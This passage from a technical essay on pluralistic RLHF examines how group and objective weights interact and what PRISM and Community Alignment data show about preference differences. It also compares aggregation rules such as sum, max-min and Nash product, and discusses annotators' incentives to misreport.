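The nurses' utility, 0.8r_1 + 0.2r_2, is then 0.5q_1 + 0.3q_2. The students' is 0.5q_1 + 0.1q_2, and the parents' is 0.5q_1 − 0.3q_2. These are the same utilities as before and predict the same choices, but the rows now sum to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. If a developer rescaled them to sum to one, the parents' utilities would become five times as large and the nurses' 1.25 times as large. With equal person weights, the weights on the original objectives would change from (0.53, 0.47) to about (0.38, 0.62). The result of this rule for making people comparable therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of objectives.

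Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that when coefficients can have either sign, any reversible mixing of the objectives leaves every prediction unchanged, provided the coefficients change to match. An individual coefficient therefore has no meaning of its own, so they interpret only each user's complete reward function and the one shared by the population. Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on large coefficients, partly to set the scale. The penalty makes training more stable, but it isn't based on how much each user stands to gain.

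Requiring the coefficients to be non-negative and sum to one rules out the version with sums and differences, where parents have a coefficient of −0.3, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. For example, if we used the nurses' and the parents' utilities as the two objectives, the students' coefficients would be (2/3, 1/3) instead of (0.6, 0.4), and every row would still sum to one.

More informative answers from annotators don't fully solve this problem. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people mark two options as incomparable when each is better in some respect, as with a faster car journey and a safer one. In their model, the answers depend only on the sum of the gaps between the options' scores and on how spread out those gaps are. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotated sets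 of objectives fit the answers equally well. In one of them, the first learned objective is

q_1 = −(1/3)r_1 + (2/3)r_2 + (2/3)r_3

and the other two follow the same pattern. A developer who puts all the weight on q_1 has chosen (1, 0, 0), which looks like an ordinary set of weights, but the resulting model treats a higher r_1 as a loss. Drago and colleagues prove that equal weights on the learned objectives avoid this problem, as do weights close enough to equal.

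As with a single reward model, people who supply more comparisons can have more influence on the learned objectives. Eldagla and colleagues pool all the comparisons, which has this effect, while Bose and colleagues avoid it by first averaging each user's errors.

### Where the formula breaks down

The conversion assumes that utilities are linear in the scores, that each objective means the same thing to every group, and that the list of objectives is complete.

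Linearity fails if a group treats harmlessness as a threshold. Suppose parents reject any answer with a harmlessness score below 2, and above that level care only about helpfulness. On one prompt they choose an answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness over one that scores 4 and 1. If their utility were a weighted sum, their coefficient on harmlessness would have to be more than three times their coefficient on helpfulness. On another prompt they choose an answer that scores 4 and 3 over one that scores 1 and 4, which requires the harmlessness coefficient to be less than three times the helpfulness coefficient, so no row of B fits both choices.

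*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a person's values as priorities with weights that sum to one, but notes that we could also treat a priority as a constraint that a rule either meets or fails. People may not know which description fits their own values.

If a utility is smooth but nonlinear, the formula still works for small changes, with B_ik as the rate at which u_i rises with r_k. But these rates change as the scores change, so no single w is right throughout training. Xiong and Singh handle nonlinear preferences in a similar way, by repeatedly optimizing a weighted sum and using the resulting average scores to choose the next weights.

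The assumption of shared meaning fails if two groups care equally about harmlessness but disagree about what is harmful. Suppose one group worries about bad medical advice and the other about insults to its religion, and one reward model r_2 averages their judgements. If both rows are (0.2, 0.8), then w is (0.2, 0.8) whatever the person weights a_1 and a_2 are. The developer could set one group's weight to zero without changing the model. Splitting harmlessness into two objectives would fix this, because the weights would become 0.2 on helpfulness, 0.8a_1 on avoiding bad advice and 0.8a_2 on avoiding insults.

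An omitted objective can do more damage. Suppose many of the students are still learning the chatbot's language, and their true utility is

0.3r_1 + 0.2r_2 + 0.5r_3

where r_3 measures plain wording. The developer has no reward model for plain wording, so B includes only the first two coefficients. Rescaling them to sum to one gives (0.6, 0.4), which doubles the students' influence on helpfulness and harmlessness because of a concern that B leaves out. Now let one response score 2 for helpfulness, 1 for harmlessness and −1 for plain wording, and let another score 1 on all three. The students value the first at 0.3 and the second at 1. But the first is better on helpfulness and equal on harmlessness, so no positive weights on those two objectives will ever favour the response that students want, even if the developer gives students all the weight.

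## What preference data show about objectives and groups

The coefficients for nurses, students and parents were only examples. Several research teams have estimated such coefficients from people's choices, and their results are evidence about whether people divide at all by which objectives they favor.

At one extreme, each group cares about exactly one objective, and no two groups care about the same one. The conversion formula then gives w_k = a_k, so a developer who sets objective weights is setting weights on groups. At the other extreme, everyone has the same row of coefficients. In that case w equals that row whatever the person weights are, so changing the person weights doesn't change the model.

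### Simulated people

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as LoRe does, by coefficients on features learned from many raters' comparisons. For a new person, the model keeps the features fixed and learns only the coefficients, which takes far fewer comparisons than training a new reward model.

In the main experiments, the raters were simulated. The researchers defined 13 simple features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and assigned each rater a like or dislike for every feature. The model didn't have access to these features, so it learned 32 of its own from about 61,000 pairs of responses. After seeing ten choices from each of 500 new raters, it predicted about 70% of their other choices. Its advantage over a single reward model grew with the number of raters in training and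 with how much they differed. The researchers also tried fitting personal coefficients to the features of an ordinary reward model, which had been trained without distinguishing between raters. This did no better than the ordinary model, so pooled training had apparently lost the differences between raters.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method, PReF, on 84 users simulated by a language model, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise answers. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF beat a single reward model by 10% to 15% on AUC, a standard measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected responses. GPT-4 labelled the learned features with descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal", which closely resemble the traits the researchers had assigned. On a second dataset, where language models supplied many of the judgements, using more than six features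 improved results little.

The same features helped with real people. Shenfeld and colleagues estimated coefficients for 28 volunteers from 15 choices each and used them to adapt GPT-4o's answers to each volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Because the baseline was the default answers, some of the gain could come from changes that almost everyone would like.

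These experiments show that the methods can find differences between people when the differences are large and fit the model, but not whether real people differ in this way.

### Real people

Much of the evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which records feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Kirk and colleagues sought out controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 1,286 of these people, using an average of fewer than four training examples per person. They reported that it predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model. A gain that large would be good evidence that people's coefficients differ and that a few choices are enough to reveal them.

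Lee and colleagues got a different result when they reran LoRe with a smaller language model. The first two columns of figures are from Bose and colleagues, and the last two from the rerun.

| Test data | Single model | LoRe | Single model, rerun | LoRe, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 40 annotators | 63.7% | 66.5% | 60.9% | 61.7% |
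| Simulated users with very diverse preferences | 86.4% | 93.8% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

Lee and colleagues' method, which allows for uncertainty about each person's coefficients, beat the single model by 1.7 percentage points on PRISM, 2.0 on the summaries and 4.9 on the simulated users. The researchers had assigned almost all of each simulated user's weight to one of ten existing reward models. Personalisation therefore helped most on the dataset where they had built in a near match between people and objectives.

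Eldagla and colleagues found a bug that helps explain the discrepancy. LoRe's released code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick out the rejected response by its punctuation. Correcting the format reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model LoRe started from. Their private correspondence with LoRe's authors indicates that the bug affected the published results.

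Their own method, reward basis decomposition, splits each coefficient into two parts:

B_ik = m_k + d_ik

Here m_k is the same for everyone and d_ik is how far person i departs from it. Setting every d_ik to zero leaves one reward function for the whole population, so comparing the versions with and without d_ik measures how much the personal part adds.

Eldagla and colleagues tried this on PRISM and on a newer dataset from Meta, Community Alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) collected Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 people from PRISM, with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each, and 200 from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. They tried between 1 and 20 features on Community Alignment.

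On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model. Adding the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and it didn't help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For new users, learning personal coefficients from five choices reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, and learning them from 50 didn't improve it. On both datasets, a person's own coefficients predicted their choices about as well as a randomly chosen stranger's.

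A method that can't detect differences would give the same result. To test for this, the researchers altered the PRISM data to give two groups of users opposite preferences along one direction in the reward model's internal representation. Accuracy rose from about 54% to 83%, and the method matched about 99% of users to the right group. If the original PRISM data had contained two groups divided this sharply along such a direction, the method would probably have found them. In the single-feature version, a person who wants the opposite of what most others want would have a negative coefficient, but only 13 of 1,000 fits on Community Alignment produced one.

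Taken at face value, these results mean that real people are close to the second extreme case, in which everyone has the same row of coefficients. But a third of the choices remain unpredicted, and we can't tell how many of those reflect carelessness rather than preferences that the features miss. The features came from the internal representation of a reward model that didn't distinguish between people, the kind of starting point that failed in Barreto and colleagues' experiment. Eldagla and colleagues also kept only the English-language data from Community Alignment, where 66% of the comparisons are in other languages. They caution that weaker preferences, or preferences that the representation encodes differently, could still exist.

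### Countries and individuals

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose one of four responses to each. For most requests, three of the responses differed along one of two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. The fourth response was a language model's ordinary answer, which the main analysis excludes. A participant's score on each dimension is the average of their choices, with 0 for one end, 0.5 for a balanced response and 1 for the other end.

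In all five countries, people's scores varied widely around a centre near the balanced response, and a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The English-language answers of nearly all 21 language models in the comparison leaned towards secular values and autonomy. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models.

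Some of the spread within countries must be noise. If the requests were split equally between the two dimensions, each score is based on about seven choices at most. People who picked among the three responses at random would then get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and they would be scattered across all four combinations. A score from one short survey is therefore a rough guide to a person's values.

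Even so, if every country's average score is near the middle and individual scores vary widely around it, nationality is a weak predictor of an individual's score. Suppose average scores were 0.45 in one country and 0.55 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. Nationality would then account for only about 6% of the variation between people, and someone guessing a participant's country from their score would be right about 60% of the time.

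This doesn't rule out real differences between groups. Eldagla and colleagues tested whether coefficients predict individuals' choices, which is harder than detecting a difference between averages. A thousand people making 19 comparisons each, the median number in PRISM, would provide 19,000 choices. If those choices were independent, the share favouring shorter answers would have a standard error of less than half a percentage point. A two-point gap between groups could therefore be detectable but useless for predicting what any one member wants. Bose and colleagues similarly object that sorting users by demographics can overlook variation within each group.

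The evidence therefore suggests that nationality is a weak predictor of a person's values, but it does not establish whether groups have different average coefficients on objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The conversion formula requires those averages because it uses one row per group.

### Who is inside an objective

A harmlessness score already combines the judgements of the people who trained it, and usually no one can separate those judgements again. The public dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic has 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, according to Zhang and colleagues, but doesn't record who made which comparison. Each prompt also has only one annotator, so we can't use the dataset to find out whether two groups of annotators would have judged the same response differently. The PRISM alignment project describes the crowdworkers who supplied early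 human feedback as a narrow and unrepresentative set.

The responses annotators choose from also affect whose views a score can represent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. If a language model produces four secular replies, a religious annotator can still pick the kindest or the clearest, but the data won't record that he wanted a reply that affirmed his faith.

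When the researchers sampled four responses to each everyday request in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained one that emphasised security. When they instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, without specifying which values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

They also trained models on PRISM's prompts, using a language model as a judge that always preferred one of the four kinds of values. The trained models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance when the responses came from ordinary sampling, but about 70% to 90% of the time with the more varied responses. The dataset's original responses therefore give little information about some value differences, even if the annotators differ strongly. This weakens Eldagla and colleagues' null result on PRISM more than their null result on Community Alignment,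 which used the more varied sampling.

In the grief example, the users also disagree about what counts as helpful. Both replies are harmless and meant to help, so changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness won't give each user the reply they want. If most annotators are secular, the secular reply will score higher on helpfulness, and raising the weight on helpfulness will increase its advantage.

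People can agree on the weights and still want different responses, like the two groups with different ideas of harm. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *How we can better align large language models with diverse humans*, PRISM asked participants which behaviours mattered to them, such as reflecting their values or being factual and honest. Suppose Ann and Ben each give a coefficient of 0.5 to factual accuracy and 0.5 to reflecting their values, so their rows of B are identical. If Ann is religious and Ben is not, they may still want opposite replies to the message about loss, because a reply that reflects Ann's values doesn't reflect Ben's. Coefficients of opposite sign on religious language could capture this difference, but a single reward model for "reflects the user's values" couldn't.

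The evidence about harm is less direct. Community Alignment asked people which response they preferred, which mixes their idea of harm with how much they care about it. Researchers can separate the two by asking members of different groups which of the same two responses is more harmful. If their answers differ, they disagree about what harm is. If their answers match but they prefer different responses overall, they may be weighting harm differently. Zhang and colleagues point to DICES, a dataset in which several annotators judge the safety of each conversation. Community Alignment, their own dataset, has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, which allows a similar comparison of overall preferences.

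### Uncertain coefficients and unreadable features

Even with good questions, most datasets contain too few choices per person to estimate coefficients precisely. If someone in PRISM picks the shorter answer in 60% of 19 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 38% to 82%, so we couldn't tell whether this person prefers short answers or long ones. With 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, the interval still runs from 48% to 72%. Estimating coefficients on eight features at once is harder than estimating this single rate.

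There is also a conflict over how to divide a limited number of comparisons among raters. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a personalised reward model. The bound doesn't shrink to zero when a fixed number of raters each supply more comparisons, and it is lowest when every comparison comes from a newly sampled rater. Using a new rater each time is a good way to learn features that serve a whole population, but it provides almost no information about any one person's coefficients.

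The features can be hard to name. To interpret the shared reward function, Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in one respect, such as confidence or safety, and measured the direction of that difference inside the reward model. They then compared each direction with the shared reward function using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosines were detectable but very small for seven of eleven concepts, between about 0.04 and 0.08 in absolute value.

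The concept directions also depended on which model wrote the examples. For six concepts, the directions from two different models had an average cosine of 0.67, but for one of the six, repetition, the cosine was −0.25, so the two directions were weakly opposed. In a related set of concepts, the directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98, so a feature that an analyst labels "safety" on this basis could equally well be labeled "values".

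A reward function's predictions can be stable even when its coefficients are not. The researchers split 941 users of Community Alignment into two halves and fitted a shared reward function to each. The two coefficient vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but one half's function predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own function. This is reassuring for a developer who wants to predict choices, but it is another reason not to read learned coefficients as a description of what people care about.

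### How close people come to one objective each

None of the tests on real people found groups that each correspond to one objective. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with four PRISM users and eight features. One user's preferences were spread across five features, and another's were mostly on two. Four selected users can't represent a population, but they show that a person's choices can depend on more than one learned feature.

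Barreto and colleagues came closer to studying groups when they used reward models in place of raters, reasoning that each model reflects the opinions of the people who trained it. They had eight models for one dataset and ten for another. The models agreed so often that the researchers removed every example in which two or fewer dissented from the majority. On the remaining examples, personal coefficients matched or outperformed a single reward model in most cases. Rewards that stand for different sets of people can therefore still agree often, and the improvement applies only to examples selected for disagreement.

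The data do not support treating objectives and groups as interchangeable. They are more consistent with people largely wanting the same things from a response, with differences that are either small or poorly measured. If that also holds for the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, person weights can change the objective weights only slightly. Suppose every group's coefficients sum to one and its coefficient on helpfulness lies between 0.55 and 0.65. As with nurses and students, non-negative person weights can then only produce an objective weight within that range, so a developer who raises it from 0.6 to 0.8 gives helpfulness more weight than any group wants.

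## When each group has its own reward model

The coefficients come closest to Harsanyi's when a developer fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, so that w_k takes the place of a_i. Several research teams have worked on this case, and some add the groups' scores, while others maximise the lowest score or multiply the scores together. A Bradley–Terry score has an arbitrary zero and unit, which affect each of these rules differently.

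### Learning the groups' rewards

Datasets often don't record who belongs to which group, so *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from people's choices. It starts with a fixed number of reward models. It then assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators' choices, and repeats. At each step of tuning the language model, it finds the group with the lowest average score and makes an update that favours that group.

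In a small test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 80% of the simulated users preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were positive and short. The researchers designed each group to care about exactly one quality, so each objective corresponds to one group.

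In a larger test, GPT-4 stood in for the annotators, and the method sorted them all correctly into two groups within four rounds. The win rate was how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to the untuned model's. With ten majority users for each minority user, a single reward model led to win rates of 54% to 56% by the majority's standards and 45% to 46% by the minority's. The max-min method's win rates were 54.5% to 57.8% for the majority and 55.6% to 60.0% for the minority. But it learned its rewards from evenly split users, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on an even split. Max-min did better than that model for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points, but with only 50 test prompts, most of these differences could be chance.

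Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a group gets less from single-reward training than from a model tuned for it alone, which they call an impossibility result. Their lower bound on the loss is larger for groups that are small or have distinctive preferences, which helps explain why minorities do badly. Max-min doesn't necessarily avoid the loss, since any shared model must fall short for some group when different groups have different best models.

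Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, learn rewards for individuals or clusters of people using features that everyone shares. They tested this on the five most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit summaries, with 5,373 comparisons from each. With an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, personal and clustered reward models predicted choices significantly better than a single one. These models did better when training could adjust the shared features as well as the coefficients. This may partly explain why Eldagla and colleagues, who kept their features fixed and had far fewer comparisons per person, found no benefit from personal coefficients, but five annotators are too few to settle the question. Park and colleagues tested their rules for combining rewards on scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence,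 which represent different objectives rather than different people.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, assume that the dataset records which party (a person or a stakeholder group) made each comparison. They fit all the parties' rewards together on shared features, so each additional party helps them learn the features. They then judge each candidate model by the least favourable rewards that are plausible given the data. Under a max-min rule, this can make a party look worse off just because it supplied little data.

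Their opening example has three responses. Half the population values them at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so a single reward model can't identify the middle response as a compromise. Giving each half its own reward model and maximising the minimum or the product of the two rewards selects the middle response. Maximising the sum doesn't, because all three responses have the same total, so finding the compromise depends on the rule as well as on the separate rewards. It also depends on excluding random choices, because a coin toss between the two extreme responses gives each half an expected 0.5 too.

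In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, their method came closer to the best possible product than two methods that pooled everyone's comparisons. One of the pooled methods gave every party equal total weight but still fell well short, however much data it had. Equal influence over a single reward model evidently can't replace separate reward models when parties want very different things.

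### Groups that share objectives

Xiong and Singh's framework goes beyond the linear utilities of the conversion formula by giving each group a threshold c_i and an exponent p_i of at most 1, as well as its own coefficients on the shared objectives. If S_k is the average score on objective k minus the KL penalty, group i is satisfied when

(Σ_k B_ik S_k^(p_i))^(1/p_i) ≥ c_i

With p_i = 1, the left side is the ordinary weighted sum. As p_i falls towards minus infinity, the left side approaches the lowest score, so every objective has to reach the threshold. The scores must be non-negative for the formula to work in general.

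The framework has two possible goals. Under "consensus", training brings the list of scores as close as possible to the region where every group is satisfied. Under "aggregation", it measures the distance d_i from the scores to each group's own region and minimises

(Σ_i a_i (d_i²)^q)^(1/q)

where q is at least 1. Larger values of q give more attention to the group furthest from satisfaction.

The person weights a_i appear only in the second goal, where a group's influence also depends on its distance d_i from its target. With q = 1, a group's influence on the next set of objective weights is proportional to a_i d_i. If nurses and parents have equal weights but parents are three times as far from their target as nurses are from theirs, parents have three times as much influence. A group can therefore gain influence by setting a higher threshold.

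Xiong and Singh tested consensus with two artificial groups and compared it with a version of max-min training. Their method ended closer to the target in seven of ten settings. But in the five settings that used harmlessness and helpfulness, the second group only required both scores to be at least zero, which the first group's target already ensured. The task was therefore the same as satisfying the first group alone, and the distances match their single-group results to within 0.001.

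### What each rule compares

Suppose again that each group has its own reward model, and that nurses and parents score two responses as follows. In the lower half of the table, both of the parents' scores are 5 higher, which doesn't change their predicted choices.

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 2 | 3 |
| Parents | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |
| Parents, with 5 added | 6 | 5 |
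| New sum | 8 | 8 |
| New minimum | 2 | 3 |

The first response initially has the higher minimum score, and then the second does, although nobody has changed their mind. The sums are tied both times. But if we double the parents' original scores instead, the first response has the higher sum, 4 to 3.

Summing the groups' scores therefore requires unit comparability, so that a point gained by nurses can be compared with a point lost by parents. Maximising the minimum score requires level comparability, because we have to know who is worse off. If the scores are averages, as in MaxMin-RLHF, they also need a common unit, because rescaling one group's scores can change which average is lower.

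The third rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. If V_i is the average score that a model gets from group i's reward model, and b_i is the score that the group would get at some baseline, the rule maximises

Π_i (V_i − b_i)

Multiplying the parents' scores and baseline by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the ranking stays the same. Adding 5 to the parents' scores and baseline leaves every product unchanged. The rule therefore doesn't need the groups' scores to share a unit, but its result can depend on the baselines. In the example, if the parents' baseline is −1 and the nurses' is 0, the products are 4 and 3, and the first response wins. If the nurses' baseline is 1.5 instead, the products are 1 and 1.5, and the second response wins.

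For small changes, the product acts like a sum with weights a_i = 1/(V_i − b_i), where V_i − b_i is the group's gain. The equal-range weight of relative utilitarianism is similar but uses the group's range instead of its gain. Both weights ignore how much a group has at stake.

Other rules lie between these. Park and colleagues combine the scores of N people or groups for each response using

(1/t) · log( (1/N) Σ_i e^(t·r_i) )

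This approaches the average score as t approaches 0, the lowest as t becomes very negative, and the highest as t becomes very positive. Raising everyone's scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. But raising only the parents' scores by c multiplies their term in the sum by e^(tc). With t = −1 and c = 5, that factor is about 0.007, so the arbitrary choice of zero for the parents' scores acts as a hidden weight that cuts their influence by more than 99%.

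Zhong and colleagues instead use the power mean, which raises each V_i to a power before averaging. The unit in which each V_i is measured then acts as a hidden weight, except when the mean is a product.

The two families also apply at different stages. Suppose one model's responses score 4 for nurses and 0 for parents on one prompt and the reverse on another, while a second model's responses always score 1 for both groups. The first model wins by 2 to 1 if we take the minimum of the groups' average scores, but the second wins by 1 to 0 if we take the minimum for each response, as in Park and colleagues' method. Nurses and parents might reasonably disagree about which is fairer.

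### Fixing the zero

Neither algorithm in MaxMin-RLHF sets the zero points of the groups' rewards. Unless the developer adds a step to set them, the group that counts as worst off depends on the starting values and the course of training.

Zhong and colleagues set the zero by assuming that each party's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features plus a constant C_0, which is the same for all parties and large enough to keep every value positive, so that products make sense. They acknowledge that a different C_0 may lead to a different best model. For example, say that before the constant is added, nurses score one response −3 and parents score it 4, while both groups score another response 0. With C_0 = 5, the products are 2 · 9 = 18 and 5 · 5 = 25, so the second response wins. With C_0 = 20, the products are 408 and 400, so the first response wins, as it would if the scores were added.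 A larger constant makes the rule less protective of the group that does badly.

Using the same constant for everyone also assumes that a response whose features are all zero is equally good for every party. That is hard to justify for features taken from a neural network, because adding the same list of numbers to every response's features would shift each party's scores by a different amount without changing how any party compares two responses.

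Xiong and Singh use a reference policy, a fixed model whose average score on every objective is set to the same constant. Doing the same for groups would set each group's zero at how well the reference model serves that group. A developer can do this easily by sampling responses from the reference model and subtracting their average score. This choice of zero is also reasonable for Nash's product if the groups would be left with the reference model when they failed to agree.

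When the rule is to raise the lowest group score, measuring each group's score from the reference model assumes that this model treats all groups equally well. If it leans towards secular values, as nearly all the models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison did, religious users still start at zero like everyone else, and the rule ignores their initial disadvantage. Suppose tuning then raises religious users' score by 1 and everyone else's by 0.9. The rule would treat everyone else as worse off and favour them in the next update.

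Park and colleagues mention a third possibility, subtracting each person's minimum reward before multiplying. A language model can produce almost any text, so the minimum may come from a threat or a page of nonsense that no sensible developer would release. The result could then depend on how much each group dislikes such responses.

Zhong and colleagues also propose a rule that doesn't use rewards, so it needs neither a zero nor a unit. It averages the parties' margins of preference on each pair of responses and then, like Nash learning from human feedback, selects a model that no other model beats on average. Each party's margin can't exceed 100%, so the rule, like a vote, can't reflect very high stakes.

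### Reasons to misreport

If a larger scale brings more influence, groups have a reason to exaggerate, and they can do so without reversing any preference when separately fitted rewards are summed. Suppose parents pick the more cautious of two responses 73% of the time, so their reward model scores it 1.0 higher. If they agree to pick it whenever they notice any advantage and reach 99%, the difference grows to 4.6, and their influence on the sum becomes more than four times as strong.

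When the rule is to maximise the minimum gain, a group can benefit by understating its gains instead. Suppose nurses and parents can divide 4 points of gain over a reference model in any proportion. Maximising the minimum gives each group 2. If parents choose so erratically that their recorded scores halve, equalising the recorded gains gives them about 2.67 true points and leaves nurses with 1.33. Halving the parents' scores would not change the split under Nash's product, but parents could still benefit from a false claim about their baseline. If they made it appear 1 point higher than it is, they would get 2.5 points.

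Park and colleagues give an example in which annotators report how much they like each of two answers as a probability. One annotator's true report is (0.6, 0.4), and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). The rule takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives (1/3, 2/3). If the lone annotator reports (13/15, 2/15) instead, the result is (0.6, 0.4), which is what that annotator wanted. This works however many other annotators report (0.2, 0.8).

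*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies annotators who misreport comparisons to steer the final model. According to Zhong and colleagues, it shows that methods like theirs are not necessarily safe from manipulation and that truthful reporting trades off against collective welfare. Their own guarantees assume honest feedback.

Park and colleagues encourage truthful reports by charging annotators for their effect on others. Their mechanism chooses the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Each annotator then pays the amount by which their participation increased the others' total distance from the chosen opinion.

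Suppose three annotators want the first answer to have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and we use squared differences as the distance. The pooled probability is the average, 0.4. The third annotator's loss from disagreement is 0.16. The others lose 0.08 in total and would lose nothing without the third, so the third is charged 0.08. Reporting 1 instead of 0.8 would move the average to about 0.47 and reduce the third annotator's own loss by 0.049, but it would raise the charge by 0.062. The third annotator therefore does better by reporting honestly, and Park and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the others report.

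The proof assumes that annotators care only about the charge and how far the pooled opinion is from their own, that the designer knows how to measure this distance, and that everyone trades distance against the charge at the same rate. If the third annotator minded charges only half as much as assumed, exaggerating would cost them the equivalent of 0.031, which is less than they would gain from it. Assuming a common rate between disagreement and money is itself an interpersonal comparison, and the assumption is least plausible when some groups are much richer than others.

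Someone must also be able to collect the charge. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect it through taxes, or a technology company through annotators' pay. It is harder to see how anyone could collect it from users who give feedback for free.

The mechanism doesn't determine which pooling rule is best, either. Park and colleagues show that each rule in their family maximises welfare under some distance, so choosing the distance amounts to choosing the rule.

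### Who counts as a group, and for how much

Zhong and colleagues take as given who the parties are, how much weight each gets, and whose preferences are admissible. They weight all parties equally and describe this as a normative choice.

Giving groups equal weight doesn't give people equal weight when the groups differ in size. If there are 900 nurses and 100 parents, and each group's score represents its average member, equal group weights make each parent count nine times as much as each nurse. Weighting groups by size gives every person the same weight, but parents then have only a tenth of the total. Using the minimum of the group scores ignores size altogether, so a group of one person could direct all of training.

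The way a developer draws group boundaries also matters, because a group may benefit from being counted as two, whether the rule weights groups equally or protects the lowest group score. If a developer divides nurses into hospital nurses and clinic nurses who want the same things, equal group weights raise the nurses' combined share from one half to two thirds. That split doesn't change the minimum score. But if the new groups want different things, the minimum can change, because people who were part of an average now have their own score that the rule must protect.

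Clustering doesn't remove these decisions. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer sets the number of clusters, and the algorithm groups people in whatever way best predicts their choices. It might put people who like short answers together, even if patients and carers are the groups with the strongest claims to separate treatment. Inside each cluster, a single reward model still pools everyone's judgements. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pooling favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. A minority within the parents' group can therefore lose out, just as parents might in the whole population.

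Cost may also limit how many groups a developer recognises. *MPO* (2025), which proposes combining already-trained models, describes max-min training as unstable and expensive, partly because it needs several reward models.

Deciding which clusters to include is perhaps the hardest part. If one cluster consists of people who want the chatbot to insult a religious minority, a max-min rule will prioritize raising their score whenever it is the lowest. Excluding them gives them a person weight of zero, which a developer would have to justify with reasons from outside the comparisons.
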